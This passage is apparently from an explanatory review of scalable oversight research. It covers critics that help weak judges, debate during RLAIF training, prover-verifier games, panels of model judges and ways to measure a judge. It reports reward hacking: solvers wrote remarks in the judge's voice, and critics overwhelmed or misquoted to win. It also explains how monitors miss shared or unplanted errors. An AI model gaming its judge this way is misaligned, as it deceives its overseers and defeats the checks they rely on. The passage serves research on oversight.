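| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

The gains are in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. In the three pairings that improved, judges endorsed fewer wrong solutions without rejecting noticeably more right ones. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

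Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps a judge only if two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objection rather than summarise it as testimony. In the two pairings that failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges did much less checking of their own once they had the critic's objection. Because there were only five pairings and both conditions failed together, the experiment can't show which matters more.

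Checking the critic's objections is worthwhile because a reported fault is often easier to verify than a whole solution. If the critic names an input that breaks the program, the judge can run it. Suppose 20 of 100 solutions are wrong, and the critic correctly objects to 16 of them but also wrongly objects to 20 of the 80 right ones. Only 16 of its 36 objections (44%) are justified. If a check confirms 90% of the real faults and 10% of the false ones, about 14 of the roughly 16 objections it confirms are justified. For the same reason, a marker's suspicion needs investigating before it is treated as a finding.

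The method depends on faults that a judge can check. It is easy to test the claim that a particular input gives the wrong output, but checking the claim that a history of the war neglects its economic causes may take as much knowledge as writing the history. The method also needs a good critic. The usual way to train one relies on a stronger model to annotate critiques, which the developer of the strongest model doesn't have. To avoid this reliance, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, train critics by reinforcement learning.

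### Training against a critic

So far the critic has helped with a finished answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), uses a critic during training by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A solver answers a competition mathematics problem, and a critic, which is the same model in another role, attacks the solution. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model, votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

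Without the critic, the solver learned to write remarks in the voice of the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training. The judge's own written checking shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the modest two-point gain because a developer with no answer key can't tell when to stop training. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* also found that a critic helped. When researchers picked the solution that the judge rated highest from as many as 20, the chosen solutions became less accurate. Adding a critic removed the problem, although the test used only ten programming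 questions.

The critic can exploit the judge as well. In early runs it wrote at great length and won almost every time, so the researchers limited it to 50 to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will hack the judge unless something restrains it. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and most of its written answer, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made up for much of this. A reply is one way to check a reported fault, since the solver has a strong incentive to point out quotations it never wrote.

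Kenton and colleagues also rewarded a critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic learned this only slowly, even though a similar model trained only to classify solutions did well, so the critic could identify more correct verdicts than it could persuade the judge to accept.

The judge in these experiments assessed only the final answer, so the results do not show that the explanations became sounder. The solver still skipped steps late in training. The researchers could measure the hacking because mathematics problems have an answer key, but the tasks that most need oversight do not have one.

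### Questions from someone who doesn't know the answers

A weaker model or a person could question a stronger model before deciding whether to believe it, much as an oral examiner asks unpredictable follow-up questions. The results so far are discouraging. In Carro and colleagues' consultancies, where a judge questions a single advocate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy as a judge fell from 84.4% to 76.6%. Elasky and colleagues let the judge ask questions between rounds, found no significant effect, and dropped the idea.

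A judge who doesn't know the subject can ask a good question but still be unable to tell a good reply from one that is merely fluent. Each reply also gives an advocate of the wrong answer another chance to persuade the judge.

An overseer who doesn't know the right answer can still detect some errors by asking questions whose answers constrain one another. For example, the overseer could ask a model in one session whether Earth's axis keeps pointing the same way all year, and in a separate session which way the northern end of the axis points in June and in December. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, even if the overseer can't tell which. Because the sessions are separate, the model can't see its first answer and make the second fit it. The method misses a model that is consistently mistaken, such as one that answers both questions as if the axis rocked back and forth over the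 year.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a stricter rule: people who question a model should accept a claim only because it has passed checks, however persuasive the conversation was. Each check must have a known limit on its chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is at most one half and the checks are independent, a false claim will pass all ten of ten checks less than once in 1,000 times. Such checks are hard to find outside mathematics and programming, and hard to make independent. If a misleading argument that gets a claim past the first check would also get it past the other nine, those nine add no protection.

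### Training a solver to convince a small checker

Prover-verifier games try to make explanations checkable from the start. One solver learns to convince a small checker of correct answers, another learns to fool it with wrong ones, and the checker learns to tell them apart. If v(x, z) is the checker's confidence in solution z to problem x, the ideal result satisfies two conditions:

completeness: if the solver's solution z has the right answer, v(x, z) = 1

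soundness: if any solution z′ has a wrong answer, v(x, z′) = 0

The second condition covers every possible wrong solution, including ones written to deceive. Training can only approximate this condition, because it exposes the checker only to the deceptive solutions that the dishonest solver has found so far.

The game resembles the workshop that taught markers to spot bought essays. The markers studied assignments that had misled them, and the checker trains on solutions an opponent wrote to mislead it. Both need someone who knows the truth about the practice cases. The checker learns from problems with known answers, and developers have to hope it does as well on problems whose answers are unknown.

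Training a model to write checkable solutions reduced its accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that a model Kirchner and colleagues trained this way in 2024 solved 60% of a set of school mathematics problems, while a model trained only for correctness solved 80%. Kim and Lee instead train a solver only to be correct, and a second model, the translator, rewrites its solutions so that the checker can follow them. Their solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translated solutions were right for 56.9%, while a single model trained in the older way got 22.3%. Kim and Lee point out that this last model had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score.

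Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the solver's answer, as 99.8% of them did. This is weaker than the usual sense of the word, since a proof can be sound without describing how the solver found the answer. An overseer who can follow the proof still has a good reason to accept the answer. Kim and Lee also did not test whether people find the translations easier to check than the originals, and what suits a model with 1.5 billion parameters may not suit a person.

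### Second markers who make the same mistakes

Model judges often overlook the same things, so adding another can be less useful than adding a second human marker, who would seldom miss what the first missed. *SLMJury* (2026) combined small language models into panels of three that voted on whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best of ten panels was right 89.61% of the time. If three judges of that accuracy had made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would have been right about 97% of the time. Voting improved accuracy so little because the best judges shared most of their mistakes.

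Shared training data is a likely cause, and using models from the same family may make the problem worse. Elasky and colleagues always used a critic and judge from the same company or model family. A reader commenting on *When does debate help a weak judge* suggested that such a critic might miss the same errors as its judge. The researchers thought this likely but had not yet tested it.

In Carro and colleagues' study, panels of seven judges drawn from several companies' models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% accuracy when they discussed a debate. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 slipped from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. When a judge disagreed with the majority in the panels of copies, they gave way more often if their answer was right than if it was wrong. In the mixed panels, dissenting judges gave way more often when they were wrong. Agreement between copies of one model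 is therefore very weak evidence, like a teacher giving the same essay the same mark twice.

Shared errors also limit any procedure that begins with a disagreement. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work out together why they disagree, and a weak judge verifies their conclusion. The judge therefore doesn't have to choose between two sophisticated arguments. But if both models make the same mistake, they have no disagreement to resolve, so the judge never checks it.

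### What an overseer can do that an examiner cannot

An overseer can ask a model the same question a thousand times, changing one word each time, and compare the replies, whereas a student would start to remember the question after hearing it once. The overseer can also have one copy of the model answer while another looks for faults, and can test a judge on as many cases as the budget allows.

An overseer can easily measure a judge in the way that researchers measured markers with bought essays, and can use more test items than most universities could afford to buy. The overseer takes solutions known to be correct, plants a mistake in some of them, and counts how many the judge finds. If the judge finds 160 of 200 planted mistakes, its sensitivity is about 80%, give or take 6 points. Its specificity is the share of unaltered solutions it accepts as correct.

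Planted mistakes may be easier to find than natural ones, however. Training a model to win the judge's approval removes the mistakes that the judge catches and leaves the others, so a judge that finds 80% of the planted mistakes could find a far smaller share of those that remain. Wen and colleagues saw a similar gap when they tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model that other researchers had trained to write them, but little better than guessing on programs from the model that Wen and colleagues had trained. A fairer test would use wrong answers from late in the model's own training. An overseer could collect them on problems with known answers, where a program can pick out the wrong answers that the judge approved.

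A model in training also gets far more attempts at its judge than a student gets at an examiner. Procedures that have worked for decades in schools have never been tested against that many attempts. AI companies may not have tested them that way on their main models either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.
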